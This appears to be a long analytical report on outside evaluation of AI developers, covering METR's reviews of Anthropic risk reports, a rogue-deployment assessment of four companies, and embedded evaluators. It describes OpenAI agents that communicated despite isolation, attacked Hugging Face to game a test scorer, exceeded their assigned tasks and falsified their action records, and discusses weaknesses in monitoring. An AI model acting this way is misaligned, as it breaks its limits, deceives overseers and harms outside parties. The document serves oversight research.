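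The charge is most convincing when a developer reports only that outside results were consistent with its own, because readers are reassured but cannot check the claim. It is less convincing for gpt-oss. OpenAI sought advice while it could still change the experiments, acted on half of it, and published its reasons for rejecting some of the rest. It would not have needed to do all this if it had wanted only an endorsement. METR then published its own account, including the question that OpenAI had not answered.

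Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar exchange for evaluators who work inside a company. The developer would make a senior employee accountable for its response and publish which recommendations it will adopt. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. These steps would force the people who can stop a release to receive an evaluator's objection and answer it publicly, but they would not let the evaluator stop the release.

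Readers could also tell more easily whether a result could have affected a decision if the developer had said beforehand what result would change its mind. METR suggests that developers publish their risk thresholds and avoid changing them for each new model. Because thresholds sometimes have to change as tests improve, METR also proposes a compromise in which developers update their thresholds regularly but show them to the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them.

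## Reviews of developers' own risk assessments

A developer can use a new model inside the company for months before anyone outside sees it. Partly for this reason, METR has shifted some of its work from testing models before release to examining developers' own risk assessments. Since October 2025 it has reviewed several of Anthropic's written arguments about risk, assessed four companies together, and studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

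### Why a test at release can come too late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing AI models just before release is suitable only if most of the danger comes from customers, and describes three risks that begin earlier.

Someone could steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model without the developer's safeguards. Employees could secretly misuse a powerful model. An AI agent working inside the company could pursue goals nobody intended, possibly even during training, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. Theft is particularly hard to address late, because thieves can still take existing weights after a company withdraws a product or stops using a model internally.

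METR therefore recommended that developers test a model for dangerous capabilities before using it widely in-house, and try to forecast its capabilities before training it. It also wanted better security for model weights, better monitoring of internal agents, and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

The usual reply is that most people are still first exposed to a model when it is released. Criminals who could never have stolen it can then open an account. METR accepts this, writing that testing before release can prevent many harms, such as cybercrime by customers, and that developers should continue it.

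When a model should be tested depends on the risk. SecureBio mainly tests whether a model would help outsiders misuse biology, so release is a sensible deadline for its tests, provided nobody steals the weights first. METR studies automated research and agents escaping human control, both of which could start inside the company before release.

Much of METR's argument was hypothetical in January 2025, but it is less so now. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) points out that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing, before any release. It also warns that evaluators short of time and computing power could let dangerous models reach the public untested, so there is still a case for testing at release. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had three recent unreleased models in November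 2026 that had finished training between July and October. A test tied to release would not yet have covered any of them.

### Reviewing an argument

In a review, an evaluator judges whether the evidence in a developer's risk report supports the developer's conclusion about how much risk its models pose. When the evaluator runs its own test, by contrast, it chooses the tasks and measures the results. For the main claims in a report, METR rates how adequate the information is and how rigorous the analysis is, then gives its own view, so it can agree with a claim and still find the argument for it poor.

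A review can cover matters that no test of the model would reveal, such as what the company rewarded during training or how it monitors its agents. But the reviewer works mostly with the developer's data and may not know what is missing.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against describing such reviews as "verifying" or "auditing". Cotra works at METR but was writing in her own name. She argues that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. On this view, a reviewer is more like the referee of a scientific paper than an accountant. She concludes that the evidence should be public, because a field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements others cannot examine.

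### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models might act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and rated it very low but not negligible. It covered nine ways this could happen, including hidden flaws in code and interference with government decisions. The rating rested on three claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

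Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by another Anthropic team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) adds that METR could talk to Apollo about the early checkpoint of Opus 4 that Apollo had tested.

METR asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist similar to the one it had used with OpenAI, then requested more detail on five points, including the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors and whether any employee had reported a problem with the risk report. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies. This was a limited check, but it was more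 than METR did a month later for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, when it verified none of OpenAI's answers.

Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning. METR could hardly have discovered the problem by testing Opus 4, and Anthropic might not have looked again if METR hadn't asked.

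METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its draft review had listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, of which three significant and nine minor issues remained after revisions by both sides. METR thought Opus 4 might hide misaligned goals or recognise tests without ever reasoning about either in writing. METR also thought Anthropic had not explained how it determined the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of future models.

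None of this changed METR's conclusion, largely because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much harm. That reason becomes weaker as models become more capable. METR recommended that Anthropic develop ways to determine the upper limit of what models can do once they can complete tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions Anthropic had made to the report. METR considered their scope, the reasons for them, whether they struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether they affected its disagreements with the report. The redactions were small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. They included details of how the company trains its models and filters its data. METR found them justified. The only redacted details material to METR's assessment were about how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from earlier models, and at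 METR's suggestion, Anthropic described in the public version what it had shared with METR. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication but made no changes.

The review appeared on 28 October 2025, five months after the release of Opus 4, so it could not have affected the decision to release the model. Bowman and colleagues describe the report as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's safety policy.

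### Agreement despite weak evidence

METR's next two reviews concerned Claude Opus 4.6. For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, Anthropic again gave METR an unredacted report. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, but it doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. Opus 4.6 might have behaved well because it recognised them as tests, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour they had missed.

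METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but it exists only after release, so a reviewer advising Anthropic on whether to launch the model would have had a weaker case for the same conclusion.

In May, METR (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and noted that people find it hard to estimate the effects of such use accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also pointed out that AI might speed up research substantially, and so increase the danger, long before it could automate research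 fully.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. A system card could truthfully have called METR's findings "consistent with" Anthropic's and left out this criticism.

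METR reviewed the original and a later version of both reports, and recommended that readers use its review of the original. Otherwise, a developer could respond to criticism by improving the text, and the public would have no record of how weak the first argument was.

### Four companies at once

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It published its findings in May in the Frontier Risk Report.

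Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought. The companies also answered METR's questions with non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly the technology was advancing. METR combined this with its own evaluations and published research. It wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided what confidential information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report after that.

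METR organised its evidence into means (the harmful actions an agent is able to take), motive (whether it might attempt them) and opportunity (whether it could succeed despite the company's safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to stop it. The companies therefore could not count on their internal monitoring to prevent every small rogue deployment. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

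The four companies had no right to approve the public report, unlike OpenAI in its contracts for pre-deployment testing. METR sent the four companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made small edits in response to their comments.

The companies still had considerable influence. Any of them could leave without METR disclosing it, so readers cannot rule out that a fifth company joined and withdrew. Companies could also remove or anonymise their own non-public information, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

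METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies also affected its choices. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A regulator or large customer might want those comparisons, but a company that expected to rank last would have had good reason to stay out of a voluntary pilot.

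METR wants the whole industry to adopt periodic assessments of this kind. They would cover a company's internal use of AI as a whole, including unreleased models, instead of one model at a time. They would not depend on release dates, which would reduce the pressure of a launch. The main drawback is that a company can change a great deal between assessments. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training within about four months, so an evaluator who came twice a year could miss the period when the company first used one. Periodic assessments therefore work best alongside tests of particular models. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

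### Two reviews of the August risk report

Anthropic published its second full risk report on 14 August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company used the 186-page report to raise its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept its estimate for automated research at "low", but with less conviction, because the models now did too well on its best tests for the results to be informative. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review but had not.

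METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report under very different conditions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact or veto their text but did neither. They made minor edits after its feedback and changed none of their conclusions. They had started the review before Anthropic announced new terms for independent evaluators, under which METR staff moved into the company in October. They expected later reviews to follow different rules.

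METR's review of the section on automated research appeared on 5 November and drew on far more evidence, because METR had spent most of the autumn studying the pace of research at Anthropic.

### How fast Anthropic's research is moving

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked with Anthropic for just over 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their combined effort equalled that of about two and a half full-time people.

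thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The list includes test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, internal surveys, and figures on how much code staff and AI agents produced. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

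METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Anthropic made about as much progress in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two. The estimate varies with the choice of data and method, as these figures show:

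| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) | Infobae |
| Index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Infobae |
| Index, other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Bot Mutiny |
| Index, models from all developers | 1.4 times | Bot Mutiny |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | Infobae |

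METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The low result for all developers is harder to interpret. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent jump look larger than it was, or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the overall rate has doubled, then without the help of AI Anthropic would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

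Anthropic employees who used the best internal model reported much larger effects, saying in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company equally. For example, if half the time needed to develop a model goes on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half on experiments that take as long as before, the company would develop models only about 1.85 times as fast.

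Scripps News reports some disagreement and uncertainty among METR's staff, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of those who worked on the study accepted the estimate of about two. The index consists of tasks that software or a language model can grade, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of these bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still mainly assisted researchers and could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, although they saw signs that this might change soon.

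### Almost a factor of two

The figure matters partly because a doubling in the speed of AI progress is one of the thresholds for automated research in Anthropic's policy. In August the company said it was below that threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), its public risk report described research as much faster with AI's help, but less than twice as fast.

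The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in it was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold, and that the public report understated the acceleration.

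The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so they cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The difference between the two versions of the report matters more. The public version made Anthropic seem more certain of its position than it was, and nobody outside the company would have known this if METR had not seen both.

### What Anthropic removed

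METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

A year earlier, METR had called Anthropic's redactions small and justified. By November 2026, METR had stronger rights to disclose what was missing, but readers could check less of its argument. This is partly because METR had better access, and the data that best explain why a company's research is speeding up are also the most useful to its competitors. Even the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, so other experts who saw it might have reached a different estimate.

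Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

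That argument is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Investors might welcome the news that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast, so letting METR publish this finding does not show that Anthropic would allow the publication of one that hurt its business. The argument also does not rule out sharing the evidence with a few more people. The blogger thezvi, for example, supports a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the company.

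McCandlish said that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of the pace of its research "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

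## Evaluators working inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company, with nearly the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee. By contrast, METR's study of Anthropic's research pace relied on data and interviews that the company agreed to provide. Six METR staff have worked as embedded evaluators at Anthropic since October 2026. OpenAI let outsiders in for six days in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked another company.

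### What working inside adds

An evaluator who tests a model through an API learns how it handles the evaluator's own tasks. But the danger from an AI agent inside a company also depends on which systems it can reach, what credentials it holds, and whether anyone reads the alerts when it misbehaves. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues consider whether a developer could copy its systems for outsiders to test remotely. They think outsiders would struggle to confirm that the copy was accurate, because the real systems change constantly.

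Published figures are also a poor substitute for working inside a company. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of its agents' activity. But its monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A small unmonitored share can include the most important activity, and an outsider who saw only the percentage would have had little reason to ask about those tests.

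Embedded evaluators can compare a company's written rules with what staff say they do in practice, and can test whether the safeguards work on live systems. For example, Anthropic reports that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. An evaluator inside the company could read the rule for deciding which agents need a sandbox, ask engineers about the exceptions, and test what an agent outside a sandbox can do.

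Evaluators inside a company can also study models that customers never receive, and the mid-training checkpoints that Apollo wants outsiders to examine. While OpenAI was training o3, for example, the rate at which the model voiced awareness of being tested rose from 2% to over 20%.

The developer's own tests may also need checking. Charnock and colleagues cite a reward-seeking model that Anthropic calls "Hacker-Opus". Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, although it tended strongly to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

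For the developer, the main advantage is security. Evaluators on the premises can use company laptops, so the developer does not have to send credentials to an organisation that might lose them, as METR lost an API key in March 2026. But evaluators in the office can also overhear conversations and notice things outside their assignment. Charnock and colleagues suggest seating them away from unrelated work and requiring them to wait before joining a competitor. Employees can sometimes join a competitor immediately, so an evaluator under such a restriction may be less of a risk than an employee.

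Evaluators began working inside frontier developers in March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses. METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI in October.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate on its premises. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The team used about $400,000 in free API credits.

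The evaluators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts, records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method likely to miss agents that had contributed in other ways. After the evaluators pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back in mid-August and supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. The two sets together contained about 1,300 different transcripts.

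The team then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. On the last visit they learned that a word they had taken for a project phase was part of an agent's name. If they had left after two days, they would have published a less detailed account and might never have corrected this mistake.

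OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Errors in the test had made many of these agents' tasks impossible, and the agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They divided up the work, and during its active periods one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments. METR concluded that the attack grew out of these shared projects and that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked rather than steal the answers. They took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

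The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all apparently small experiments. The team found no larger deception, but good enough tampering might have left no trace.

About 95% of the agents were instances of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator who tested only models awaiting release would not have had access to the main model involved. METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and reported that it cheated unusually often. This was a useful warning about how one agent behaves on one task, but it could hardly have shown what hundreds of agents would do together.

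### What the investigators could not see

The team could not run the research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody could change one detail of a task and see whether the model still joined the attack. The team also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI provided some several times. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

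OpenAI chose the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and METR agreed to seven questions about what the agents did and why. Those questions excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how serious the security breach was, whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work, and a later intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own infrastructure. A customer deciding whether to trust OpenAI would probably ask about the safeguards and the fixes first.

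Three people had six days to read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that the behaviour it described was malicious and deceptive.

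Another problem was that the model the team used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had given them a misleading picture. They expected their work to contain other errors they had not found, and were less confident in it than in investigations of simpler incidents. But without AI they could not have done a comparable investigation in the time available.

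The figures for the message board's size and the number of agents are probably more reliable than the explanation of why the agents acted as they did. The team could count messages and check samples, but the explanation depended more on interpretation by a model that was not neutral.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the engagement's scope and terms. METR's private report contained over 100 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

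METR also changed the emphasis and tone in places after feedback from OpenAI. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, by contrast, METR had said that OpenAI's review changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. In an unusually candid footnote, METR explains that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot tell how much harsher the text would have been if it had not needed OpenAI's goodwill.

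### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues argue that developers and embedded evaluators should settle seven questions before starting work. The table summarises the options and the paper's interim recommendations.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on those agents, model alignment, other areas | At least the first three |
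| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All of these, with the access of comparable employees |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until the work is complete, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuous work, plus investigations after serious incidents and major changes |
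| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agreement on all four in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, a government body | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body |

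The main argument for keeping evaluators inside a company continuously is that developers change their systems quickly. Evaluators who are already inside can also start investigating an incident sooner. The team investigating the Hugging Face attack arrived on 29 July, 16 days after the end of the period it was studying, and then had to learn how OpenAI's data worked.

Other industries have similar arrangements. In the United States, federal law requires an inspector to be present while a slaughterhouse processes animals for human food. The nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each power plant, and a banking regulator keeps examiners at the largest banks. Unlike evaluators who enter an AI company by invitation, these inspectors work for the government, and the companies cannot make them leave.

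When evaluators cannot yet work at a company continuously, each way of timing a review has a weakness. A developer that chooses the date may invite evaluators when it expects favorable results, and one that knows the schedule has time to make things look better before they arrive. If an event is supposed to trigger a review, evaluators depend on the developer to report it. Unannounced visits avoid these problems, but the developer still has to vet the evaluators, prepare laptops and make staff available.

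Legal protection matters because evaluators may do things that would normally get an outsider taken to court, such as trying to get past a security control. Charnock and colleagues suggest a "safe harbour", a promise that the developer will not sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. They also want the agreement to preserve any right to blow the whistle to the authorities.

They are wary of publishing only a notice that a review took place, since readers might take the developer's participation as evidence that its practices are adequate. They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings while still disclosing the dates and purpose of the review. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company would have most reason to use it when the findings were worst. The authors recommend against letting developers block findings.

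Sending serious concerns to a government body is the strongest option in the table. Charnock and colleagues want it as a fallback when a company's own oversight has failed, but they expect it to be hard to arrange while companies can decline to host evaluators.

The Hugging Face investigation met some of these standards. METR published a detailed account, and OpenAI extended the visits when the data proved inadequate. But the work began only after the harm had occurred and covered a narrow set of questions, and OpenAI had broad redaction rights.

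### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside team whether or not its competitors did the same. He promised the team ongoing access, desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops, and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessment teams. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to expand outside evaluators' access, to a level like an employee's. Charnock and colleagues also record general support, well short of a commitment, from Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

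The terms took longer to settle. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in its negotiations.

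### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

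METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

On paper, this is a major improvement on OpenAI's terms for pre-deployment testing, which required the company's approval. It is also narrower than Amodei's September proposal, which would have let Anthropic redact commercially sensitive information. That could cover almost anything about how a company trains its models. Anthropic says that METR's November study of the company's research pace, which allowed broader redactions, is separate from this arrangement.

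Press accounts differ on how Anthropic restricts confidential material. CNA's short version describes customer data, privileged material and some architectural details as grounds for redaction. Reuters's fuller account says customer data, privileged information and architecture are off limits to METR. Both could be true if Anthropic withholds this material and can also remove any that METR comes across by accident.

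The difference matters most for architecture. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to check whether a new architecture makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. If METR can see the architecture but not describe it, it could publish its conclusion and tell readers that details are missing. Without access, it would have to infer the answer from the model's behaviour or rely on Anthropic's account.

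### Three levels of evaluator

The METR arrangement is the highest of three levels that Anthropic is developing.

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Who is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions | Nobody named in October |
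| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

SecureBio published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish once the review is finished. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was in talks with others, including Hugging Face.

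Starting with narrow access is reasonable when an evaluator and a developer have little experience working together this closely. Biological findings also need careful handling, which is a reason to remove dangerous details, but the first level gives Anthropic control over the whole text. Anthropic also decides who moves up, which gives evaluators at the first level another reason to avoid annoying it.

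### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In an open letter published on 8 October 2026, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and to support open discussion between them and its own safety staff.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

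Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, gave a similar account. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned OpenAI's remaining staff that working closely with outside safety groups could cost them their jobs, but did not describe a similar conversation.

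OpenAI rejects this explanation. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. They also said that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described in their letter and that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. They did not say what the researchers had done, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

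thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

Both sides agree that the stated issue was the handling of information, but they disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and whether that was the real reason for dismissing them. The public evidence does not settle either question. A company would be reckless to host evaluators if it could not punish genuine leaks. But an employee whose job is to answer an evaluator's questions needs to know beforehand which answers are allowed.

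The dismissals could make OpenAI's staff more cautious, whoever is right. Employees who do not know what their colleagues did wrong cannot easily avoid doing the same, so the safest course is to say less to METR. Charnock and colleagues already expected that some employees would censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels evaluators cannot see. In mid-October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help, although an employee might still fear an investigation afterwards.

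The three researchers also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI replied on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them. It has since signed long-term agreements with METR and three other organisations, as ITPro reported, so the feared break with METR has not happened.

### Size, closeness and withdrawal

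Some security specialists doubt that embedded teams are large enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs wrote that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while designing their own tests. He thinks that whatever they miss will never appear in a press release. He still thinks the arrangement is better than nothing and recommends treating it as a pilot.

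A team of six can do a lot on a narrow question. The Hugging Face investigation took three people six days on site, or 18 person-days, and six full-time people work more than that in a week. The two inspectors at a nuclear plant also show that a small resident team can be useful, although a power plant changes much more slowly than an AI company and its inspectors are backed by a regulator.

AI could help METR read more, but the Hugging Face investigation shows that it can introduce many errors. Charnock and colleagues suggest bringing in several evaluation organisations as the work expands, which would also add expertise that METR lacks. But few people are qualified, so these organisations may have to take staff away from testing models before release. For now, readers can reasonably rely on METR's findings about what it examined, but those findings don't show whether there are problems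 elsewhere in Anthropic.

Another worry is that evaluators who share an office with a company's staff will adopt the staff's point of view. Charnock et al. propose rotating evaluators, having colleagues outside the company review their findings, requiring them to disclose conflicts of interest, and making them wait before they can work for a developer they have assessed. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States already face a similar one-year wait. A drawback of rotation is that each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

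These measures deal better with personal loyalty than with an organisation's need for access. METR's footnote on the Hugging Face investigation was about its relations with companies in general, and the investigators had spent only six days at OpenAI. Even if METR had rotated them, it would still have wanted developers to invite it back. Review by colleagues outside the company would catch some softened language, but those colleagues also work for METR and share its need for access.

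Anthropic and OpenAI could also end their arrangements, which are voluntary. A company under commercial pressure might shorten the next agreement, narrow its scope or choose another evaluator. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who welcomed Anthropic's decision in Global Security Mag, thinks companies have their own reason to continue, because a model that goes rogue is a business risk. That is true, but a company may think it can manage the risk without outsiders, especially after they publish something damaging.

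Publicity gives METR's access some protection. Anthropic has announced that access and METR's right to publish, so a complete withdrawal would be hard to hide and awkward to explain. A gradual reduction would be easier to hide and explain, for example if Anthropic refused a few requests for data or its staff no longer had time for interviews. METR could report such restrictions under the terms it proposed in October, which call for transparency about limits on access. Regular reports would also help, because readers could compare what METR was able to examine from one quarter to the next.

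## Funding, selection and legal requirements

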